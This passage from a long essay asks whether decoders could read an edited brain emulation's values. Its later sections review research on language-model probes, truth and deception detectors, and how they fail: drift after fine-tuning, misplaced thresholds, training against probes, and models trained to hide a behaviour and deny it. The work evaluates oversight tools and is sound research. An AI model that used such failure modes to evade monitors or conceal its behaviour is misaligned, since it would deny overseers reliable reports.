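- Therefore even a perfect reading of her occurrent state does not settle whether she holds the value.

A person's thoughts and feelings at a given moment can still be evidence of what they value. People who love their children tend to think about them fondly, so detecting a parent's fond thoughts about their child would make it more likely that the parent loves that child.

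Schwitzgebel gives an example of one occurrent thought with different dispositions behind it. Juliet, a white woman, is watching a Black child and a white child play on a beach when the words "black skin really is more beautiful than white" come into her mind. She is not aware of any insincerity. In one version of the story, all her reactions at that moment fit the thought, though they will soon change back. In another, her reactions are mixed, as they usually are. In the last, almost none of them fit. She would judge the white person more beautiful in most comparisons, and if her husband asked her at that moment, she would deny the general claim. Schwitzgebel calls this last thought a "wraith" of an attitude. A perfect transcript of her inner speech would be the same in every version.

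Juliet's brain activity may differ between the versions, for example in how she responds to the other bathers, but the same problem can arise even with a record of every neuron's firing. A connection from a neuron that is silent during the recording has no effect on the recorded activity, but it may affect what Juliet does when her circumstances change. Two brains could therefore have the same activity for a few seconds and still support different dispositions.

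### Reading the physical basis

Dispositions have a physical basis, however, that someone might be able to read directly. An engineer can tell from a glass's structure that it would break if dropped, without dropping it. A person's dispositions depend on the connections and other properties of her neurons. fMRI and EEG don't record these, but the operator of an emulation of her brain would have all of them. Schwitzgebel is open to identifying an attitude with the physical basis of its dispositions if that helps to explain how attitudes cause behaviour.

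This is a good reply to the claim that no physical record could reveal a value. The argument from dispositions applies only to readings of activity. However, someone could have a record of the structure without knowing which dispositions it supports. Engineers can predict that a glass will break because they have a theory of how cracks spread, tested by breaking a lot of glass, but nobody has a comparable theory of loyalty.

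Fragility is also a fairly simple disposition, whereas valuing a marriage involves many dispositions, and the brain connections behind them serve other purposes too. Different structures might produce the same dispositions, as in Schwitzgebel's aliens, so a decoder trained to detect loyalty in some people's brains might fail on others. To find out which connections support loyalty, researchers would have to study how people with those connections behave in many situations, which they had hoped a scan would make unnecessary.

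### An edited value that feels like her own

Suppose an operator edits an emulated woman to make her loyal to him, and the edit also convinces her that she always was. She says that she is loyal and believes it. She wants to help him, thinks it is good that she wants to, and helps him in every kind of situation. All five parts of a sincere value are present, and she now values loyalty to him on all four accounts, so a readout that reported sincere loyalty would be right.

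Her only mistake is about where the value came from. Some people would say that a value somebody else installed can't really be hers. Watson raises this problem for Frankfurt in his introduction to the 1982 collection. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to be content with their place in society, and they might well have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Watson thinks that brainwashing has to be analyzed differently from compulsion, and he admits that his own account has the same problem.

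To find out where the woman's loyalty came from, the operator would need a copy of her from before the edit, as he would to check an implanted memory. He would also have to ask separately whether she is sincere and whether her values were altered. The edit changed what she values, but she holds her new values sincerely, so she would pass a perfect test of sincerity and still be flagged by a perfect detector of altered values.

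### A value that nothing has tested

An emulated archivist says she would never sell confidential files. She would sell them for a large enough sum, but she doesn't know this, and nobody ever offers to buy them. When she thinks about bribery, she disapproves of it, just as an incorruptible archivist would. A decoder that read only these thoughts could not tell the two archivists apart, however many times the operator repeated the test.

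On Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts, she could take the money out of weakness and still value honesty, as the unwilling addict values abstinence while taking the drug. On Schwitzgebel's account, the fact that she would take the money counts directly against her valuing honesty. Not every lapse counts this way, because dispositions show themselves only when other things are normal. Schwitzgebel discusses a skater who believes that the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. The skater's silence is no evidence that he thinks the ice is safe.

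An examiner would therefore have to decide in advance which situations count. Few people would call the archivist insincere for handing over a file to save a child's life. Schwitzgebel allows that some minor attitudes may never show, but he thinks our most important ones do. He suspects that people who express lofty sentiments, such as the idea that a human life is worth more than any sum of money, often hold them only shallowly.

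### An ambivalent emulation

Schwitzgebel's example of ambivalence is Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred would react with gratitude if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if Bertie looked sleek and confident. He has both dispositions at once, even while he is working and not thinking about Bertie. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful.

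A loyalty edit might leave an emulation ambivalent, so that she was loyal when the operator asked for help and resentful when he gave orders. A decoder that could only answer "loyal" or "disloyal" would give different results depending on what she was doing during the recording. If it classed her as loyal 60 per cent of the time, she might be ambivalent, or she might be firmly loyal and the decoder poor. To find out which, the operator would have to check whether the answers changed with the situation or were scattered at random.

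Complete knowledge of her dispositions might not settle the matter either. In the paper on professed beliefs, Juliet is a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but expects less of her Black students. Philosophers have offered at least five verdicts on cases like hers:

- She believes in equality, and her other reactions are habits or associations that fall short of belief.
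- She doesn't believe in equality.
- She switches between believing in it and not believing in it.
- She believes in both equality and inequality.
- She is in between, so it is not quite right either to say that she believes in equality or to deny it.

Schwitzgebel holds the last of these views. The disagreement is not about what Juliet would do. Watson might add another verdict for an extreme case, since he is inclined to think that a person whose standpoint has split badly enough no longer has one. Researchers training a decoder on people like Juliet would have to choose between these verdicts before they could label any recordings.

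### Requirements for a test

A test of sincere values would need a clear definition of what it measures, training data labeled with people's true values, coverage of untested situations, and a very low error rate.

To define the target, the designers would have to state which parts of a sincere value they meant to measure, over which situations, and what result they wanted for someone ambivalent. They would also have to separate the value from whatever usually accompanies it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate this with apples. A neural response may seem to represent ripeness, but if the ripe apples in the experiment are all red, it may represent colour instead. One of their measures of how well a response r represents a feature s is

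I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone sees the response, and I(s; r) is the amount by which the response reduces it. Suppose that half the apples are ripe and the response depends only on colour. If every ripe apple is red and every unripe one is green, the ratio is 1, a perfect score. With a variety in which colour has nothing to do with ripeness, it falls to 0.

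Loyalty to an operator and fear of him might go together in every emulation he has edited. To separate them, he would need some emulations that were loyal but not afraid and others that were afraid but not loyal. Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the rest of the brain uses the response. A signal that tracked loyalty but had no effect on what the emulation did might be a by-product. For simplicity, Pohl and colleagues leave out representations of goals, which can occur independently of the state of the world, so researchers would have to extend the framework before applying it to values.

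Ground truth is hard to obtain because nobody but the subject knows the right answer, the same problem that made accuracy impossible to measure in court. A decoder trained on what people say about themselves will learn to predict those statements, which the operator could get by asking. Records of people's conduct would be slow to collect and would omit situations they never faced. The operator of an emulation knows exactly which parameters he changed, but he can't tell from that alone whether the edit altered a value.

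To judge how an emulation would behave in untested situations, he would have to test a wide sample of situations. If its loyalty fails in a share f of the situations that matter, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. If it fails in 1 per cent of them, he would need 299 tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. This assumes that he can draw at random from all the situations that matter, but nobody has a list of them. Just ten yes-or-no differences, such as whether she is tired or whether anyone is watching, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

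The error rate matters most when altered values are rare. Suppose that an operator makes 10,000 edits for other purposes, such as treating phobias, and that one in 100 also alters a value. He tests every emulation afterwards with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, assuming that the test works as well on edited brains as on others. Of the 100 emulations with an altered value, the test flags 90. Of the 9,900 without one, it wrongly flags 990. The share of alarms that are right is

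90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 per cent. If he treated every alarm as proof, he would wrongly conclude that he had altered the values of 11 emulations for every one whose values had really changed.

With the same sensitivity, he would need a specificity of about 99.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct, and 99.9 per cent for nine in ten to be correct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent, he would have to test about 3,000 emulations with values he knew were unaltered and get no false alarms. Retesting the flagged emulations would raise the share of correct alarms from 8 to 45 per cent if the errors in the two tests were independent. But a decoder that mistakes fear for loyalty in one emulation will probably do so again when that emulation is retested.

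## Whether decoders still work after the brain is edited

The estimate that only 8 per cent of alarms would be right assumed that a test works as well on edited emulations as on unedited ones, but it may well work worse. An operator would train the decoder on people whose values he had independent reason to be sure of, or on the emulation he planned to edit, while he still trusted what she said. After the edit, he would be applying it to a brain that differed from any it was trained on, and it would still produce an answer even if that answer was wrong.

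### Changes to the value and changes to its code

A decoder relies on the neural code for a value, meaning the activity that goes with holding it. Suppose the operator edits a loyal woman's brain to treat a phobia. Side effects of the edit might change her loyalty, the neural code for loyalty, or both.

| Side effect of the edit | What happens to her | What the old decoder is likely to report |
|---|---|---|
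| The value changes and its code stays | She stops being loyal, and her activity comes to resemble that of disloyal people in the training data | "Not held", which is right |
| The code changes and the value stays | She is as loyal as ever, but different neurons carry the signal | Possibly "not held", which is wrong |
| Both change | She stops being loyal, and her activity resembles nothing in the training data | Either answer |

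After an edit, the operator sees only the decoder's output. If the output changes from "held" to "not held", the person may have lost the value, or her brain may now encode it differently. If the output stays the same, the edit may have had no side effects, or it may have changed both the value and how her brain encodes it.

### A reversed value that the decoder misses

A decoder can fail even if the code for the value stays the same. Suppose it uses two signals. One, v, is positive when a person is loyal to the operator and negative when she is hostile to him. The other, c, rises with the attention she pays him. Loyal people in the training data paid him more attention than others did, so the fitting procedure gave the two signals equal weight:

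score = 0.5v + 0.5c

The decoder reports "held" if the score is above zero. Before the edit, v and c are both 2, so the score is 2. The edit turns the woman against the operator, and she starts to watch him more closely. Now v is −2 and c is 3, and the score is

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

The decoder still outputs "held", although her loyalty has reversed. A decoder that used only v would have given −2, which is correct. With c at 3, this decoder's output would change only if v fell below −3.

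The fitting procedure included c because attention and loyalty go together in unedited people, so using both signals improves accuracy. Suppose that each signal separates loyal people from disloyal ones by two standard deviations and that the noise in the two signals is independent. Using v alone, the best threshold would classify Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of people correctly. Averaging the two signals reduces the noise and raises this to Φ(√2), or 92 per cent. Researchers who chose the decoder with the highest accuracy on held-out, unedited people would therefore choose the one that fails after the edit.

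### Codes that change without an edit

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed neurons in mice for a month while the animals did a navigation task. Single neurons gradually changed what they responded to, although the mice already knew the task. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, decoders trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on more distant days.

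Drift can be severe. Schoonover and colleagues (2020) recorded from the part of the mouse cortex that first processes smells. A classifier they trained on the first day to identify odours performed close to chance after 32 days. The loss was smaller in the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of smell processing. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that accuracy fell over four weeks from 56 to 37 per cent in anaesthetised mice and from 52 to 33 per cent in awake ones, still much better than chance.

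In the same experiment, a classifier trained on anaesthetised mice and tested on awake ones, or the reverse, did worse than one tested in the same state four weeks later, even when the anaesthetised and awake recordings came from the same day. Anaesthesia wears off and leaves the connections between neurons largely as they were, so it is a milder intervention than many edits an operator could make.

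There is some evidence of drift in people too. In the fMRI study *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*, a decoder for tastes was less accurate when its training and test data came from different days. The drop was only just significant (p = 0.044), and a decoder for odours showed no significant drop.

Some apparent drift comes from changes in what the animal is doing. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found that arousal and running affect activity in many regions, including some that don't reliably represent the pictures the mice were looking at. The operator of an emulation could remove much of this variation by starting every recording from the same saved state, but not all of it if the edit itself made the emulated subject more alert or changed where she looked.

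### Signals that stay readable

A decoder can keep working despite drift. Driscoll and colleagues could still read stable information from the whole population of neurons for more than a week. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes one explanation, that much of the change happens in combinations of neurons that don't affect the readout. For example, if two neurons have equal weights and one becomes more active by the same amount that the other becomes less active, the decoder's score does not change.

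The same cancellation can hide a real change in a person's values. If the edited woman's attention to the operator had risen to 6 instead of 3, her score would have been 2, the same as before the edit. A decoder's insensitivity to a change is useful only if the change is unrelated to what the decoder is meant to measure.

In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had done the same reaching task for up to two years. Fixed decoders that used the recorded neurons directly got much worse over time. But the main patterns in how the neurons varied together stayed stable, and after aligning these patterns across days, the researchers could decode the monkeys' movements throughout. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* also cites evidence that such patterns last when they matter for behaviour.

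People who control a cursor or a speech device through a brain implant often have to recalibrate it, partly because the electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons. Recalibration is possible because the user can be given a target to aim at, so her intention is known. An emulation has no electrodes to shift, but a decoder of her values can't be recalibrated this way, because nobody can tell her what to value for ten minutes and rely on her doing it.

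### Functional alignment and what it assumes

Lining up activity between days is a form of functional alignment. Researchers also use functional alignment to transfer a decoder from one person to another, as Tang and Huth (2024) did in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. James Haxby and colleagues introduced a well-known version, hyperalignment, in 2011. They scanned volunteers watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used the responses to align the volunteers' brain activity. Decoders trained on other people's data then did as well on a given person as decoders trained on that person's own data.

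To align an edited emulation with her earlier self, an operator could show her the same film before and after the edit. Let each row of X be her activity at one moment of the film before the edit, and the same row of Y her activity at that moment afterwards. He looks for the rotation R that minimises

‖X − YR‖²

which is the total squared difference between the old activity and the rotated new activity. He can then multiply any new recording by R and apply the old decoder. Nobody has to say what she was thinking, so the method needs no labels.

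Alignment improves decoding across people. Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity*, trained a decoder to identify which of 982 pictures a person was looking at. It was right 24.3 per cent of the time with a learned alignment for each person and 18.8 per cent without one. They trained the version without alignment on each person separately, so some of the gain may come from pooling data across people.

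The method assumes that each moment of the film means the same thing to her before and after the edit. This is reasonable for most films, but it may not hold if the operator uses pictures of himself. Suppose her signals in response to one picture were (2, 2) before the edit and are (−2, 3) now. If he allows mappings that can stretch as well as rotate, the alignment can learn to turn (−2, 3) back into (2, 2). The decoder then gives a score of 2 because the alignment has removed the change he was looking for.

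He could avoid this by using material that has nothing to do with him, such as films of landscapes, but he would then have to assume that the mapping he learned from them also fits loyalty. Franco and Goard (2024), in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, give a reason for caution. They used classifiers to follow three features of a task in one region of the mouse cortex and found that the neural representations of some features were more stable over time than others.

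A rotation also preserves the distances between patterns, which an edit may not do. Ordinary drift seems to preserve them fairly well. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that earlier research found drift within a single region to be consistent with rotation. The evidence from artificial neural networks is less favourable.

### Probes in fine-tuned language models

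Developers routinely edit language models. They train a base model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights and alter its behavior. They can also record all of its internal activity, as an operator could with an emulation. Several studies have trained a small decoder, called a "probe", on the internal activity of one version of a model and applied it unchanged to a later version. These probes are unrelated to the probe items in a concealed information test.

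In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models to detect properties of a user's message, such as whether it contained personal information, then tested the probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Storing the weights less precisely reduced the probes' area under the curve by 0.05 or more in about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance, so in most cases the information was still there but fine-tuning had changed how the models encoded it.

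The results depended heavily on what the probe detected. Large drops occurred in 57 per cent of cases for personal information but only 8 per cent for a probe that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that resembled them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found that probes for unsafe requests were robust. Although the direction in the model's activity that separated unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees after further training, the area under the curve changed by no more than 0.027 on held-out requests from the set used to train the probes. On a separate set, the change ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

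A simple model predicts that if the direction a probe relies on rotates by an angle θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82 per cent at 35 degrees. In the models with the most rotation, Tsatsos's probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, probably because some of the rotation was in directions the probes didn't use. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

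Probes that detect unsafe requests can also perform worse after a model is fine-tuned. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on the same requests Tsatsos had used. The probes' scores fell by about 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale after developers fine-tuned a small model to refuse harmful requests.

For an edited emulation, the fine-tuning that matters most targets the property the decoder reads. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their chat versions. Probes trained on the base models to detect whether a statement was true carried over almost perfectly to the chat versions. In one model, their accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the chat version.

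Training did change the code for refusal, the behaviour it was meant to change. Chat versions learn to refuse harmful requests, which base models seldom do. Du and colleagues identified the direction in each model's activity that went with refusing, then added each one to the chat model's activity while it answered harmless requests. The chat model's direction made it refuse all of them, while the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. Similarly, a loyalty decoder might work better after treatment for a phobia than after an edit to the person's loyalties.

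Directions for character traits may last longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted the directions for four traits from early versions of a model and found that adding them to the finished chat model still made it show those traits. This is the closest of these results to values, but it doesn't show that a probe could use the directions to measure the traits accurately.

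### An accurate ranking with the wrong threshold

These studies mostly report the area under the curve, which measures only how well a probe ranks cases. An edit that raised every emulation's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but it would move many emulations from just below the threshold to above it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with probes for harmful requests. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests and kept it fixed when they updated the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case it rose from 1 to 15 per cent. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.006, so checking only the ranking would have missed the problem.

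For the operator whose 10,000 edits included 100 that altered values, a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would be correct in about 48 per cent of its alarms. If the edits raised the false alarm rate to 15 per cent, the test would flag almost 1,500 emulations whose values had not changed. Even if it caught all 100 altered ones, only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

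Tsatsos's probes also responded to a correlated feature, like the attention signal in the worked example. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. This rose to 38 to 68 per cent when Tsatsos applied them to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's output.

### Why retraining needs labels that an edit can spoil

Duan could retrain probes with the old labels because the labels described the messages, and a request for help with a crime is harmful whichever model receives it. The label "loyal" describes the emulation, so the edit may have made it false. If the operator retrains his decoder on the edited emulation with her old label, it will learn to classify her present state as loyal, whatever that state is.

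Asking an edited brain emulation whether it is loyal gives only weak evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 edited emulations are loyal and 40 are not, and all the loyal ones and 30 of the disloyal ones say they are loyal. A decoder that learned to predict their statements perfectly would appear 100 per cent accurate when checked against those statements. It would be right about the loyalty of only 70 and would miss 30 of the 40 disloyal ones.

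The operator can make the problem worse by using the decoder to design the edit. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when developers train a model to lower a fixed probe's score, the score can fall while the behaviour the probe is supposed to detect continues. Similarly, if an operator keeps adjusting an edit until the decoder's output indicates loyalty, he may have changed how the brain encodes the attitude without changing the attitude. To check the result, he would need a decoder that he did not use to design the edit.

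### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to repair an outdated decoder, and each needs something different from the edited mind.

| Remedy | What the operator needs after the edit | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Emulations he knows don't hold the value, with the same kind of edit | The edit has also changed the ranking of scores |
| Align new activity with old | Responses to the same material before and after | The material means something different to her now, or the mapping doesn't fit the value |
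| Score activity by its similarity to reference examples | Responses to examples whose meaning the edit left alone | The edit changed how she responds to some of the examples |
| Retrain the decoder | Correct labels for edited emulations | The labels come from unreliable reports |

Resetting the threshold takes little effort and corrects well for a general shift in scores. Shire and Kim rescored harmless requests with the updated model and used the results to choose a new threshold. This brought the false alarm rate back to within 4 per cent of its target in all nine comparisons in one part of their study. Resetting could not have helped in the worked example, where the score fell on the wrong side of the old threshold because a value had been reversed, not because scores had shifted generally.

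Duan reports that alignment repaired all 111 outdated probes in one set of tests without new labels, but a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost performance or reached an area under the curve above 0.70. Shire and Kim applied a stricter standard, checking the false alarm rate at the old threshold. After alignment with a general linear mapping, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they examined. With a rotation, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

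*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that a rotation may not be enough to restore a probe. Probes on a small model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, while a linear mapping, also fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Dingeto also points out that alignment corrects how a probe reads the model, not whether the model stores the right content.

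Another approach is to score a pattern by its similarity to a set of reference examples, called anchors. Patterns that rotate together keep the same angles between them, so a probe of this kind should be less affected by rotation. *Relative Representations* found that one version of this method substantially reduced the loss after fine-tuning. Another version helped on a three-billion-parameter model but made things worse on a seven-billion-parameter one.

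An operator could try these remedies together and check them with decoders for things he can verify, such as which language the woman is hearing. If those decoders fail after the edit, he has good reason to distrust the loyalty decoder too. If they still work, that is only mild reassurance, because in Duan's study the same updates spoiled some probes up to seven times as often as others.

The best labels for retraining would come from behavior. The operator could start many copies of the edited woman from a saved state, put each in a different situation, and record what each one does when she has no reason to think anyone will check. These labels would not depend on what she reports, although she might still guess that she was being tested. If the operator trusts the labels enough to train a decoder on them, he already knows how she behaves in the situations he staged, so the decoder would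 be useful mainly for situations he couldn't stage, where he has no labels to check it against.

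## Complete access to an emulated brain

An operator with complete access to an emulated woman's brain could do more than stage situations for copies of her. At each step of the simulation, he could read the state of every modelled neuron and the strength of every modelled connection, and he could change any of them. Many of the difficulties with living subjects come from scanners and electrodes and would disappear, but he would still have to work out what the recorded activity meant.

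### What full access removes and adds

Recordings from an emulation would avoid the delay of fMRI and the poor spatial resolution of EEG, and the operator could run as many trials as needed. If random noise typically puts a single recording off by an amount σ, the average of n recordings is off by about σ/√n, so 10,000 repetitions would cut the error to about a hundredth of σ. A living volunteer would be exhausted long before then, but an emulation could be restarted from a saved state. Repetition would not remove an error that is the same every time, such as mistaking fear for loyalty.

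Saved states also allow exact replay. If the operator restores a state and supplies the same inputs, and the same random numbers if the model uses any, every neuron will do what it did before. He can then change one thing and attribute every later difference to that change. For example, he could ask the woman about her loyalty in two runs that differ only in whether she has just watched him delete another emulation. Nobody can do this with a living person, who remembers the first question when she hears it again.

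He could also test whether the brain uses a signal or merely produces it as a by-product. In the apple example from Pohl and colleagues, he could set the activity that seems to represent ripeness to its pattern for an unripe apple, replay the scene and see whether the emulated woman still ate the apple. He could test a supposed loyalty signal the same way.

The record would be enormous. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and storing one byte for each every millisecond would take 86 terabytes a second, without counting the connections. The record would also lack any process that the modellers had left out of the emulation, even one that matters in living brains.

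### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers have never had a complete record of a human brain, but they have had one of a microprocessor, which is much simpler. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, accurately enough to simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

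Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out (such as the one that adds two numbers), and stores the result. Jonas and Kording could therefore check whether each method led towards the correct explanation.

They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from loading. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding, which one game happened to need while starting up and another did not, but a researcher might conclude from the removals that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

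Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though none of the five such transistors Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. Average activity in each region of the chip showed rhythms like those of real brains, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type.

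Some of the findings were correct. A method for inferring which regions influence others found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings fell far short of the explanation that engineering students learn. The data were complete and free of noise, so the shortcomings lay in the methods.

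Jonas and Kording agree that people should be sceptical about generalising from a microprocessor to a brain, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of component where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves identically every time, and researchers can manipulate any part of it. They also concede that starting a video game involves many operations at once, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. An emulation's operator could also choose simpler tasks, but it is very difficult to find one that engages only one function of the brain.

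Another possible objection is that reading a value doesn't require understanding the whole system. A classifier could surely learn to tell from the chip's activity whether it was loading Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, but it would only have to find some difference between the two recordings, such as activity in the transistors that only Donkey Kong needs.

### Probes for truth

Language models offer a closer test, because they produce statements that can be true or false and researchers can record every number inside them. A model splits text into pieces called tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, and updates these lists in a series of layers before predicting the next token. Researchers can replay any input exactly and change any activation. If complete access were enough to detect lies, researchers should be able to show this with language models.

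The usual tool is again a probe. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, take the activations x at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This is a linear probe, because it depends on a weighted sum of the activations. Other probes are small neural networks.

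Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe of the second kind for a model with 33 billion parameters. After training on statements about subjects such as cities and animals, it correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer. Its accuracy on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was only 37 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53 to 60 per cent.

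A probe that responded to whether words belong together would behave like this, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without a "not". Later researchers included negated statements in their training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they are sure are true or false, and the true ones are nearly always also commonly believed, easy to check online or accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would score as well as one that tracked truth, and researchers find it hard to label the statements that would distinguish the two.

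They also argue that a probe could give accurate answers without reading the model's beliefs. Suppose someone predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing what he says. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes, since he buys shares based on his own forecasts. To count as a belief, a pattern of activity must carry information about what is true, the system must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be mistaken.

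An operator looking for loyalty would face the same difficulty. In every case he could label confidently, "she is loyal" might coincide with "she is loyal when somebody could find out" or "she wants him to think she is loyal".

### Probes that need no labels

Edits can make old labels wrong, so an operator might prefer a method that needs none. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Whatever the truth is, the probabilities of the two should add up to 1, and a system with a definite opinion should put one of them near 0. If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, the method looks for the probe that minimises

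(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over many pairs. The first term penalises incoherence, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many datasets.

However, a probe can make both terms zero by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple factual sentences with the same adjustment, their probes still learned to do this. At one layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score for this method.

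A better adjustment might solve that problem, but coherence can't single out truth, because other properties are just as coherent. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. Similarly, the probabilities of "she appears loyal" and "she does not appear loyal" sum to 1, just as those of "she is loyal" and "she is not loyal" do.

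### Probes for deception

Truth probes can help to detect lies if a lie is a statement that the model itself represents as false. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect deception more directly. They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained the probe on the difference in activations. They reported that, with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, the probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive replies in a test based on role-playing.

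Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens. When they corrected this, the probe detected 73.2 per cent.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and lying replies from several language models, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Labeling a reply a lie requires evidence that the model knew it was false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes from the collection replies in which the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the 2025 probe and a detector that doesn't use activations performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

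Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they instructed 31 models to give false answers to trivia questions the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.50 at chance.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
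|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Lies produced by training are closer than lies told on instruction to what an operator would worry about after an edit. The probes learned from instructed lies and then failed to recognise those produced by training. The drop did not come from using an old probe on a changed system, the problem that fine-tuning creates, because Cooney and colleagues had trained a separate probe for each altered model. The areas under the curve fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the first probe, so part of the problem was a misplaced threshold.

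A fourth detector did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It was another language model that read the reasoning these models write before they answer. It did well partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

All four detectors did better on more capable models, which is some reason for optimism, but the comparison covers only lies the models were instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several. They think confident claims about what a system believes are well out of reach for current methods.

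### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to believe the new statement, or produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of altered models published by other researchers and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

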